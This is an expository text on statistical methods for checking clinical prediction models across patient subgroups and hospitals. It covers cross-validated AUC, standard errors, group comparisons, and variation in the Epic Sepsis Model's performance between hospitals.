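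Matos and colleagues call clinical value arguably the most important thing to measure, but they also want fairness checks to favour metrics that don't need a threshold, because thresholds are often arbitrary. These aims seem hard to combine. Decision curves for each group are a reasonable compromise when doctors can at least agree on a range of thresholds.

When resources are limited, there may be no fixed threshold. If B's nurses have time to call only the 200 patients with the highest scores, they reach the same patients as A's nurses. Calibration still matters if the error differs between groups, as in the earlier health plan example.

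### Calibration in small groups

Group-specific calibration is also imprecise when a group has few events. A rough 95% confidence interval for the APACHE IVa ratio is 0.75 to 0.78 for White patients, but 0.65 to 0.88 for Asian patients, who had 169 deaths. The interval for Asian patients includes the ratios of all the other groups, so we can't tell whether the score was calibrated better for Asian patients (0.77) than for Black patients (0.67).

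Calibration estimates are much less precise for smaller groups. If a model predicted seven sepsis cases in MetroHealth's "other" racial category, where seven occurred, the ratio of observed to predicted cases would be 1, but its confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 2.1. The model could be predicting more than twice as many cases as it should, or fewer than half. A calibration plot needs even more data because it divides those few events across the range of predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to test a model on at least 100 to 200 events, which many subgroups at a single hospital will never reach.

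Modenesi and colleagues decide in advance which groups have enough data. Each group they compare must have at least 100 patients and, based on the predicted risks, at least ten expected events and ten expected non-events. When the patients come from different hospitals, each group must also include at least 15 hospitals, with no hospital supplying more than 20% of the group's patients. They report any group that falls short as untested, which is more honest than reporting no problem. But with only about ten expected events, a test would still miss all but very large errors.

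## Computing AUC by site and subgroup over cross-validation folds

Two groups can have different measured AUCs by chance, even when the model ranks patients equally well in both. The size of these chance gaps depends mostly on the number of cases in each group, but also on how researchers combine cross-validation results and how many groups they compare.

Researchers need cross-validation only when they train and test a model on the same data set. A hospital testing a model it has bought can score all its patients with that model, but it still needs the standard errors and comparisons described below.

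### The procedure

1. Split the data by patient, so that all of one person's visits go into the same fold. Otherwise some people will have visits in both the training and the test data.
2. Stratify the folds by outcome and group. This means spreading each group's cases evenly over the folds, then doing the same with its controls.
3. Train the model on all folds but one, repeating every step of model building, including the choice of predictors.
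4. Score the patients in the held-out fold with that model.
5. Calculate each group's within-group AUC in that fold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other fold, and combine each group's results.
7. Calculate a confidence interval for each group's AUC and for any difference between groups.

Step 2 gets harder as the number of groups grows. Four hospitals, five racial categories and two outcomes make 40 combinations, and some will contain only a few patients. To calculate one AUC for Black patients across the four hospitals, the researcher also has to decide whether to pair patients only within the same hospital.

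### Averaging the folds or pooling the predictions

In step 6, the researcher can either calculate an AUC in each fold and average them, or pool all the out-of-fold predictions and calculate one AUC. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, show that the two results can differ widely. They trained a model to classify news articles, of which 38 (2.5%) belonged to the target category, and used four stratified folds. The AUCs in the four folds were 0.96, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.87, for an average of 0.92, but the pooled AUC was only 0.80.

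Pooling predictions across folds can lower the AUC for the same reason as pooling hospitals with shifted scores. Each fold's predictions come from a different model, and one model may give generally higher scores than another. Pooling compares cases scored by one model with controls scored by another. With four equal folds, as with four equal hospitals, about three quarters of the case-control pairs are of this kind. If the pooled AUC is 0.80 and the within-fold average is 0.92, only about 76% of these cross-fold pairs are in the right order.

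Pooling predictions across folds can bias the AUC downward. Suppose a model ignores everything about the patients and gives everyone the event rate in its training data. There are 10 cases and 190 controls, and the researcher holds out one patient at a time (leave-one-out cross-validation). When the held-out patient is a case, 9 of the 199 training patients are cases, so the held-out patient gets a score of 4.5%. When the held-out patient is a control, 10 of the 199 are cases, so the score is 5.0%. Every case therefore scores below every control, and the pooled AUC is 0 instead of the 0.5 expected from a useless model.

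The same effect occurs in a weaker form with larger folds. If a fold happens to contain many cases, fewer are left for training, so the model trained without it tends to give lower scores. Stratifying by outcome removes most of this effect, but the scores can still shift for other reasons, as they did in the stratified folds of Forman and Scholz. The bias can also be upward. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018) describes an equally useless model that has a pooled leave-one-out AUC of 1 because its scores rise when the training data contain fewer cases.

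Pooling the predictions from all folds into one ROC curve remains common. *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026), which documents software for analysing medical images, describes doing this with ten folds and calls the approach reliable and known for minimising bias. Montoya Perez and colleagues, however, call pooling "very risky" for the AUC. Their view has better support, at least for small data sets and for models that change a lot when the training data change slightly. With tens of thousands of patients, the models from different folds are usually so similar that pooling makes little difference.

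Researchers may not know which method they used. Forman and Scholz found that one version of WEKA, a popular machine-learning program, pooled the predictions in one part and averaged the folds in another. They recommend averaging for the AUC, unless the researcher wants to penalise models whose scores are not comparable between folds. The choice matters less for accuracy, because pooling only changes how much weight each fold gets. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example with folds of 10 and 90 patients, in which average accuracy is 85% and pooled accuracy is 81%.

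Both methods also have a smaller bias from training on fewer patients. In simulations from *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* (2020), cross-validated AUCs were lower than those of a model trained on the whole sample. Most of the difference disappeared when the comparison model was also trained on only 90% of the sample. The effect can be large when data are scarce. In heart-attack data analysed in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023), the estimated AUC rose from 0.71 with 196 training patients to 0.77 with 587.

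### Folds with no cases from a group

An AUC needs at least one case and one control, so averaging fails when a fold has no cases from a group. If a group has 10 cases and each one lands at random in one of five folds, the chance that at least one fold gets none is:

5 × 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6¹⁰ + 10 × 0.4¹⁰ − 5 × 0.2¹⁰ = 0.48

The first term adds up each fold's chance of having no cases, and the others correct for counting arrangements with several empty folds more than once. With 20 cases, the chance that at least one fold is empty falls to 6%. MetroHealth's "other" racial category has seven sepsis visits, so its chance is 78%. Stratifying by outcome alone doesn't prevent this, because a fold can have its share of all cases but none from a small group. Stratifying by both outcome and group prevents it if the group has at least as many cases as there are folds.

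Forman and Scholz warn that software may handle an empty fold by stopping, by skipping it, or by silently counting its AUC as zero. Suppose the five folds each have 38 controls from a group, but the group's 10 cases are unevenly spread:

| Fold | Cases | Pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 152 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3 | 114 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2 | 76 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 38 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | none |

Skipping the empty fold gives an average AUC of 0.63, and counting it as zero gives 0.50. Weighting each fold by its number of case-control pairs, as in one of the averages over hospitals, is better and gives 0.69. The empty fold then gets no weight, and the fold with one case counts less than the fold with four.

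Even with these weights, the calculation uses only 380 of the group's 1,900 pairs, because the two patients in each of the other pairs are in different folds. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds includes more pairs, and after 20 repetitions about 99% will have shared a test fold at least once. *On The Smoothness of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators Of Classifier Performance* (2019) gives a formula for a similar design, in which each pair counts only in the repetitions where the model had trained on neither patient. The researcher averages the results for each pair first, then over all pairs. Repetition makes the estimate depend less on the random assignment of patients to folds, but the group still has only 10 cases.

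Leave-pair-out cross-validation uses the smallest test fold that allows an AUC, one case and one control. It trains a model on everyone else and checks whether the model ranks the two correctly. Averaging the results over every such pair gives the AUC. Both patients in a pair get their scores from the same model, and each model trains on nearly all the data. *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* found in simulations that many standard methods had a large bias or variance for the AUC, while leave-pair-out was almost unbiased and varied no more than the best alternative.

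The drawback is that the method needs a separate model for each case-control pair. A group with 10 cases and 190 controls needs 1,900 models, which is feasible for logistic regression but not for a large neural network. Using all the pairs at MetroHealth would take about 189 million. The method also doesn't rank all the patients together, so it can't produce an ROC curve. To get a single ranking, Montoya Perez and colleagues hold out every possible pair, including pairs of two cases or two controls, and rank patients by how often they have the higher predicted risk in their pair. In their experiments, the AUC from this tournament method was as reliable as the ordinary leave-pair-out AUC.

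### The standard error of one group's AUC

A formula published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982 gives the approximate standard error of an AUC from the numbers of cases and controls:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

A is the AUC, n₁ is the number of cases, and n₀ is the number of controls. Q₁ is the probability that two random cases both score above one random control, and Q₂ is the probability that one random case scores above two random controls. Hanley and McNeil approximate these as Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

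For an AUC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. With 10 cases and 190 controls:

SE² = (0.1875 + 9 × 0.0375 + 189 × 0.0804) / 1,900 = 0.0083

The standard error is therefore 0.091, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.091, or 0.57 to 0.93. The true AUC could be little better than chance or excellent. The interval narrows as the group grows:

| Cases | Controls | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
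|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 0.091 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.041 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| 200 | 3,800 | 0.020 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 19,000 | 0.009 | 0.73 to 0.77 |

When events are rare, the precision of a group's AUC depends much more on the number of cases than on the number of patients. With 10 cases and 3,800 controls, the standard error is 0.090, almost the same as with 190 controls. Estimating a group's AUC to within 0.05 requires nearly 130 cases at this event rate.

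DeLong's method avoids Hanley and McNeil's approximations by using the scores themselves. It starts with the share of controls that each case outranks. In the earlier example of seven patients, the three cases outrank 100%, 75% and 62.5% of the controls, counting ties as half. The method then calculates the share of cases that outrank each control, which is 33%, 83%, 100% and 100%. The squared standard error is the variance of the first set divided by the number of cases, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of controls:

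SE² = 0.0365/3 + 0.0995/4 = 0.037

The standard error is 0.19, so the AUC of 0.79 from seven patients tells us almost nothing.

*Computationally efficient confidence intervals for cross-validated area under the ROC curve estimates* (LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan, 2015) extends this approach to AUCs averaged over folds. Its method calculates the same shares within each fold, so it never compares scores from different models. The resulting interval describes the average true AUC of the models trained in that cross-validation, but doesn't directly describe the final model a developer would train on all the data.

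The method was tested on simulated data 5,000 times at each of several sample sizes. With 5,000 or more patients, 94% to 95% of the intervals contained the true value, as they should. With 1,000 patients, slightly too few did, at 92% to 93%. Half the simulated population were cases, so even the samples of 1,000 had about 500 cases each, far more than many subgroups have. The intervals may therefore be considerably less reliable for a group with 10 or 20 cases.

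The standard error also has to account for repeat visits by the same patient. Twenty sepsis visits by five patients carry less information than twenty visits by twenty patients, because one person's scores tend to be similar across visits. LeDell and colleagues provide a version of their method that keeps each patient's records in one fold and treats the patient as the independent unit.

### Why the standard deviation across folds is not a standard error

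Many papers report an average AUC with the standard deviation across folds, such as 0.75 ± 0.09. The standard deviation describes how much the AUC varies between folds, each of which contains only a fraction of the group's cases. Readers can easily mistake it for a standard error.

Suppose a group has 50 cases and 950 controls, spread evenly over five folds. Each fold has 10 cases and 190 controls, so its AUC has a standard error of 0.091, and the standard deviation across folds will be about that size. The standard error for the whole group is only 0.041. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives about the right answer here, but it treats the folds as independent when any two of the five models share three quarters of their training data. A standard deviation calculated from five numbers is also very imprecise, and in this example could easily fall anywhere from 0.03 to 0.15.

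Repeating the cross-validation creates the opposite problem, a standard error that is too small. With 100 repetitions there are 500 fold results, and dividing 0.091 by √500 gives 0.004, a tenth of the correct standard error. The repetitions reuse the same 50 cases, so they can't make the estimate ten times more precise. The standard deviation of the 100 repeated averages is also too small, because it measures only how the AUC varies when the same patients are divided differently, not how it would vary with another 50 cases.

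### Comparing two groups

Two groups with no patients in common have roughly independent AUCs, so the standard error of the difference is:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Dividing the difference between two groups' AUCs by its standard error gives a z-value, and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. When the standard errors come from DeLong's method, this is DeLong's test for separate groups. For example, a group with 200 cases might have an AUC of 0.75 with a standard error of 0.020, and a group with 50 cases an AUC of 0.67 with a standard error of 0.043. The difference of 0.08 then has a standard error of 0.047, which gives a z-value of 1.7 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.17. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with one twice as large as observed.

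The paired version of DeLong's test compares two models on the same patients. It includes a covariance term because a patient who is hard for one model to rank is often hard for the other too. Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, use it to compare models that predict death after a heart transplant. The paired test would be the wrong one for comparing Black and White patients, since no patient is in both groups.

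Checking whether two groups' confidence intervals overlap is not a good substitute for testing the difference between their AUCs. If the AUCs are 0.80 and 0.70, each with a standard error of 0.03, their intervals are 0.74 to 0.86 and 0.64 to 0.76, which overlap. But the interval for the difference of 0.10 is 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes zero.

### Resampling patients or hospitals

The bootstrap is an alternative to these formulas. The researcher draws patients at random from the data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. The researcher then recalculates each group's AUC and the differences between groups, repeats both steps a thousand times or more, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

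The simplest bootstrap resamples the out-of-fold predictions without training new models. It should compare patients only within the same fold, and it misses uncertainty that comes from training. The full bootstrap repeats the entire cross-validation for every new sample. All copies of a patient have to go into the same fold, or the model will be tested on patients it was trained on. LeDell and colleagues found that the full bootstrap needed at least 400 samples to reach 95% coverage with 1,000 patients, which means training at least 4,000 models with ten folds. Their formula needs no extra models and took less than half a second for 100,000 patients.

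Resampling patients shows how much the results might change with other patients from the same hospitals. A researcher who wants to know whether a racial gap would also appear at other, similar hospitals should resample whole hospitals, keeping all of each chosen hospital's patients. This usually gives a wider interval because it also includes differences between hospitals. The method needs many hospitals. With four, there are only 35 combinations to draw, and any given hospital is missing from about a third of the samples.

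Neither kind of resampling helps much with very small groups. If a subgroup has two cases, every bootstrap sample draws its cases from those same two patients, so the interval can't reflect how a third case might have differed.

### The gap between the best and worst group

Audits often report the gap between the highest and lowest group AUC. This gap tends to grow with the number of groups, even if the model works equally well for all of them, because more groups give more chances of an unusually high or low estimate. If five groups have the same true AUC and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the average gap is 0.12. The table shows the gap expected from chance alone for other numbers of groups, assuming normally distributed errors.

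| Number of groups | Average gap | Gap exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Testing the best group against the worst as if the researcher had chosen them in advance produces too many false positives. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and even when all five have the same true AUC, the chance that at least one pair differs significantly is about 29%. In the table, the AUC gap between the best and worst of five groups must reach 0.19 to be significant, compared with 0.14 for two groups chosen beforehand.

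A better first step is to test all the groups together with the statistic Q, used earlier for hospitals, which also works for subgroups that don't overlap. Suppose five groups have AUCs of 0.69, 0.73, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.81, each with a standard error of 0.05. The highest and lowest AUCs differ by 0.12, but Q is 3.2, less than the 4 expected by chance. These results give no evidence that the model works better for some groups than for others, although they don't rule it out.

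### The AUC parity gap in RISED

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of tests for clinical models before deployment. One test uses the "AUC parity gap", the highest group AUC minus the lowest. A model passes if the whole 95% bootstrap interval for the gap is below 0.05 and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The inconclusive category is sensible because it keeps a small audit from counting as proof of fairness. But a fixed limit of 0.05 is very strict for small groups. With five equal groups and standard errors of 0.05, the measured gap would exceed the limit about 95% of the time even if the true AUCs were identical. Each group would need about 180 cases to bring the average gap due to chance down to 0.05, assuming an AUC of 0.75 and an event rate of 5%.

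The bootstrap doesn't fully solve this, because resampling adds random variation to AUCs that already differ by chance. In the example with five equal groups, the true gap is 0, the average measured gap is 0.12, and the average gap in the bootstrap samples is about 0.16. Bellibatlu and colleagues use a version of the bootstrap that corrects for some bias, but no such correction is reliable for the gap between the highest and lowest AUC when the true AUCs are close together. They also adjust for testing eight criteria at once, but this doesn't account for picking the two most extreme groups within one criterion.

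They applied the test to one synthetic and six real data sets, including these:

| Data | Patients tested | Gap | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 2,000 | 0.059 | 0.042 to 0.066 | Inconclusive |
| Heart disease, 1989 | 61 | 0.118 | Not available | Inconclusive |
| Diabetes patients, 130 US hospitals | 19,899 | 0.262 | 0.110 to 0.346 | Fail |
| Diabetes, national survey, 2023 | 5,423 | 0.183 | 0.113 to 0.240 | Fail |
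| Heart disease, national survey, 2024 | 1,950 | 0.328 | 0.248 to 0.718 | Fail |
| Diabetes, national examination survey, 2021–2023 | 820 | 0.075 | 0.037 to 0.141 | Inconclusive |

The largest gap, 0.328, is one of the least reliable. Two of the racial groups in that test had about 14 and 26 people. At the survey's event rate of 7.5%, they would have about one and two cases, and their AUCs would have standard errors of roughly 0.2. Without these groups the gap was 0.221, and Bellibatlu and colleagues report that its interval still lay well above 0.05. They leave groups of fewer than 30 patients out of the verdict, but that minimum is too low. Thirty people in this survey would have only about two cases, so a minimum number of cases would be more useful.

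The gap can also be between groups defined by different variables. In the synthetic data, the lowest AUC was for patients aged 75 or over and the highest was for those whose race was "other". The same patient can be in both groups, so they aren't separate populations, and the simple formula for the standard error of a difference doesn't apply.

Chance is less likely to explain the AUC gap among the diabetes patients from 130 hospitals, since the test included nearly 20,000 of them and the lower limit of the interval is more than twice the allowed gap. But a small group can still have the highest or lowest AUC in a large data set, so readers need the number of cases in each group to judge even this result.

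### AUCs by race in a kidney disease study

Zhu, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of chronic kidney disease progression using recurrent neural network*, provide a typical published table. They used records from the University of Chicago Medical Center to predict which patients with early or moderate kidney disease would progress to a late stage. They ran tenfold cross-validation with 100 random trials and reported the average AUC for each racial group, with the standard deviation across trials in brackets. In a harder version of the task, they left out records from stage IIIb, the stage just before late disease. These are the results for the model that used all the predictors:

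| Stage IIIb records | Prediction period | African American | White | Other | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 90 days | 0.962 (0.010) | 0.959 (0.019) | 0.965 (0.036) | 0.006 |
| Included | 1 year | 0.966 (0.006) | 0.972 (0.013) | 0.972 (0.031) | 0.006 |
| Excluded | 1 year | 0.887 (0.050) | 0.882 (0.083) | 0.938 (0.079) | 0.056 |
| Excluded | 3 years | 0.914 (0.025) | 0.898 (0.044) | 0.958 (0.062) | 0.060 |
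| Excluded | 5 years | 0.911 (0.023) | 0.911 (0.038) | 0.965 (0.047) | 0.054 |

The first two rows are reasonable evidence that the model ranked African American and White patients about equally well at this hospital. Both AUCs are high, they differ by at most 0.006, and the results vary little between trials. The AUC for the "other" group is less certain because its results vary more.

The last three rows are harder to interpret. All three gaps would exceed RISED's limit of 0.05, but Zhu and colleagues think they probably reflect small samples. A rough calculation supports this if each trial is one test fold, as the large standard deviations suggest. Dividing the standard deviations by √10 then gives approximate standard errors of 0.016, 0.026 and 0.025 for the one-year results. With these errors, three groups with equal true AUCs would have an average gap of about 0.04, not far below the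 0.056 observed. If each trial is instead a complete tenfold cross-validation, the standard deviations show only the effect of reshuffling the same patients, and the standard errors can't be estimated from the table.

The "other" group has the highest AUC in all three of these rows, and again in the three corresponding rows for a model with fewer predictors. These six results are not independent evidence of a pattern, because many of the same patients contribute to several of them. If the few cases in this group happened to be easy to rank, they would raise its AUC each time. The number of cases in each racial group and a confidence interval for each difference would have been much more informative than the standard deviations.

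### Automated searches for poorly served groups

Some researchers use an algorithm to search for groups in which a model performs badly, instead of choosing the groups beforehand. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to check for, but it greatly increases the number of comparisons. If the algorithm tests just 20 independent ways of dividing the patients, and the model's true performance doesn't differ between the groups in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

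*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* describes one such search. The algorithm tries every predictor and cut-off, such as age above or below 65, and calculates the squared difference in AUC between the two groups, divided by the variance of that difference. It splits the patients where this value is largest, then repeats the process inside each new group. Because it chooses the splits that make the AUCs look most different, AUCs estimated from the same data are likely to exaggerate the differences. The proposed remedy is to find the groups in one half of the data and estimate their AUCs in the other.

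Large differences in a search result may also have little statistical support. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used an algorithm to divide chest X-rays into 15 groups and tested a model that detects an enlarged heart. The AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, but only the group with the lowest AUC differed significantly from the remaining images. (Their test may have been conservative, since another group had an AUC of 0.79 ± 0.02, compared with 0.86 ± 0.01 for all the images.)

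The significant result is also partly due to how the search formed the groups. The algorithm used the model's own predictions, and the group with the AUC of 0.67 consisted mainly of images with high scores. AUC is usually low among patients with similar scores because there is less difference to rank them by, so the finding doesn't identify a type of patient for whom the model works badly.

A difference in AUC that is confirmed in separate data may still not appear elsewhere. Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, searched for people whose risk the PREVENT equation ranks accurately or poorly. To avoid splitting the data into small groups, they calculated a local AUC for each person from all case-control pairs, giving more weight to pairs in which both patients resembled that person. They then trained a second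 model to predict this local AUC and used its predictions to divide people into a low half and a high half.

In American survey data held out of the algorithm's search, the equation's AUC was 0.78 in the low half and 0.88 in the high half. In the UK Biobank, with 355,122 people, the order reversed, with an AUC of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.78) in the low half and 0.71 (0.70 to 0.72) in the high half. The UK intervals are too narrow for chance to explain the reversal easily. More likely, the two populations differ in ways that affect the AUC, and the division the algorithm found in the American survey does not carry over to Britain.

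## How much AUC has varied between hospitals

Tests of the Epic Sepsis Model provide some of the best evidence on how much an AUC can differ between hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals use the model, and several have tested it on their own patients. Most of these tests included more than a thousand sepsis cases per hospital, so chance explains little of the variation in AUC.

### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

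Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they used, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

Some of this difference comes from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh considers Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, but doesn't call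 its analysis wrong.

The definition of sepsis alone can change an AUC considerably. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Three common definitions gave AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same patients and scores. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures is therefore weak evidence that the model worked worse in Michigan than elsewhere.

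A better comparison comes from Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested version 1 at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital by writing to them:

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUC |
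|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

None of the nine hospitals had an AUC as high as the bottom of Epic's range, and at hospital A the model was barely better than chance. The average AUC is 0.65 if every hospital counts equally. But hospitals A and B had about 59% of the sepsis cases, so the average weighted by cases is 0.61.

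The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These traits tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects. More than 100 health care organisations still used version 1 of the model in August 2025.

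### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 combines many small decision trees instead of using one regression formula. Wong and colleagues tested each health system's tuned version, using the same definition of sepsis everywhere. The test covered 227,091 patient encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis. An encounter counted as flagged if any score before the onset of sepsis reached the site's threshold for catching 60% of cases.

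| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

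The confidence intervals for the AUCs are only about ±0.01, so the differences between most of the sites are much larger than chance would explain. Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 had a higher AUC at every site, and the gap between the best and worst sites fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Nobody tested version 2 without tuning, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from tuning and how much from the new design.

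With data from only four health systems, the AUC at a fifth is also hard to predict. The earlier formula for a prediction interval on the logit scale gives a range of about 0.49 to 0.98. The AUCs from two other evaluations of version 2 are well within this range. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 with the definition that Wong and colleagues used, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports 0.86 for 31,951 hospitalisations.

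The AUCs exclude some of the patients who most needed a warning. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. The model may also have looked more accurate than it was because staff could see its alerts, and an alert might prompt the body fluid culture and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis requires. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2.

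The ranking of the sites depends on how researchers calculate the AUC. Wong and colleagues also evaluated each 15-minute score separately, based on whether sepsis began later in the stay. The AUCs were then 0.72 in Michigan, 0.79 at OHSU, 0.76 at Emory and 0.83 at MetroHealth. Emory dropped from second place to third, although the patients and scores were the same.

### A high AUC with fewer correct alerts

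MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at OHSU or Emory. The reason is its low event rate. For every 1,000 encounters, the figures in the table imply:

- OHSU: 64 have sepsis and the model flags 38 of them. It also flags 12% of the other 936, which is 112 false alerts. About 38 of 150 alerts are correct, or 25%.
- MetroHealth: 18 have sepsis and the model flags 11 of them. It also flags 4% of the other 982, which is 39 false alerts. About 11 of 50 alerts are correct, or 22%.

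(These differ slightly from the published 26% and 20% because the inputs are rounded.)

The same calculation is simpler with odds:

odds that an alert is correct = odds of the event × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last part of the formula is 0.60/0.12 = 5 at OHSU and 0.60/0.04 = 15 at MetroHealth, so an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by three times as much at MetroHealth. But the odds of sepsis before any alert are just over a quarter of those at OHSU, so a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts are correct. If MetroHealth had OHSU's sepsis rate and kept its own sensitivity and specificity, about half its alerts would be correct.

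Although a lower share of MetroHealth's alerts would be correct, its staff would have about 50 flagged patients to check per 1,000 encounters, compared with 150 at OHSU and nearly 190 in Michigan.

When event rates are similar, the AUC is a better guide to the share of alerts that are correct. Three evaluations of version 2 had sepsis rates between 3.3% and 4.1% and used thresholds that caught about 60% of cases. The AUC was 0.82 in Michigan, where 13% of alerts were correct, 0.86 in the study of 31,951 hospitalisations, where 14.5% were correct, and 0.90 at Emory, where 25% were correct.

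### Other Epic models

Patel and colleagues collected 22 studies in which hospitals tested Epic's models on their own patients, more than 2.3 million in all. They combined the AUCs with a random-effects average. The sepsis results are for version 1 of Epic's sepsis model.

| Model | Results combined | Lowest and highest AUC | Average AUC | Epic's own figure | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 15 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 97% |
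| Sepsis | 11 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 99.7% |
| Unplanned readmission | 7 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 94% |
| Death within a year or less | 3 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 97% |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 99% |

Epic's figures are higher than the averages for all five models, though only slightly for the deterioration model. Patel and colleagues conclude from the high I² values that an average AUC won't show how well a model performs at a particular site. They are right, but I² is a poor measure of the size of the differences between hospitals. In studies with tens of thousands of patients, chance explains almost none of the variation, so even small differences can produce an I² above 90%.

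A prediction interval is more informative. A rough calculation from the 11 sepsis results gives an interval of 0.50 to 0.80 for the AUC at a new hospital, so the model could perform no better than chance there or fairly well. The interval is uncertain because nine of the results come from one hospital network and the other two from Michigan.

Some of the variation is between patient groups rather than hospitals. The lowest AUC for readmission, 0.51, comes from 467 patients receiving antibiotics by infusion at home or in a clinic. The lowest for deterioration, 0.63, comes from 500 covid-19 patients. When three hospitals near Duke University tested the readmission model on general inpatients, the AUCs were much closer together, at 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76.

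### Moving a mortality model between hospitals

The Epic studies compare one product's performance in different places. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) measured how much performance changes when a model trained at one hospital is used at another. They used 70,126 intensive care stays from 2014 and 2015 at 179 American hospitals in the eICU database. Their comparisons between individual hospitals cover only the ten with the most stays.

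For each of the ten hospitals, the study trained a logistic regression on 90% of a sample of 1,631 stays. The model predicted death in hospital from 14 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. The study tested each model on the remaining 10% and on 1,631 stays from each of the other hospitals, and repeated the process with 100 random samples. The generalisation gap is the AUC at the new hospital minus the AUC on the held-out patients at the original one, so a negative gap means that the AUC was lower at the new hospital.

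They calculated the same gap for the calibration slope, which is below 1 when predictions are too extreme.

| | Median at the new hospital | Middle half of results | Median gap | Middle half of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.801 | 0.778 to 0.832 | −0.018 | −0.065 to 0.032 |
| Calibration slope | 0.853 | 0.725 to 0.983 | −0.074 | −0.279 to 0.121 |

The typical loss of AUC was small, and in many cases the AUC rose. Calibration suffered more.

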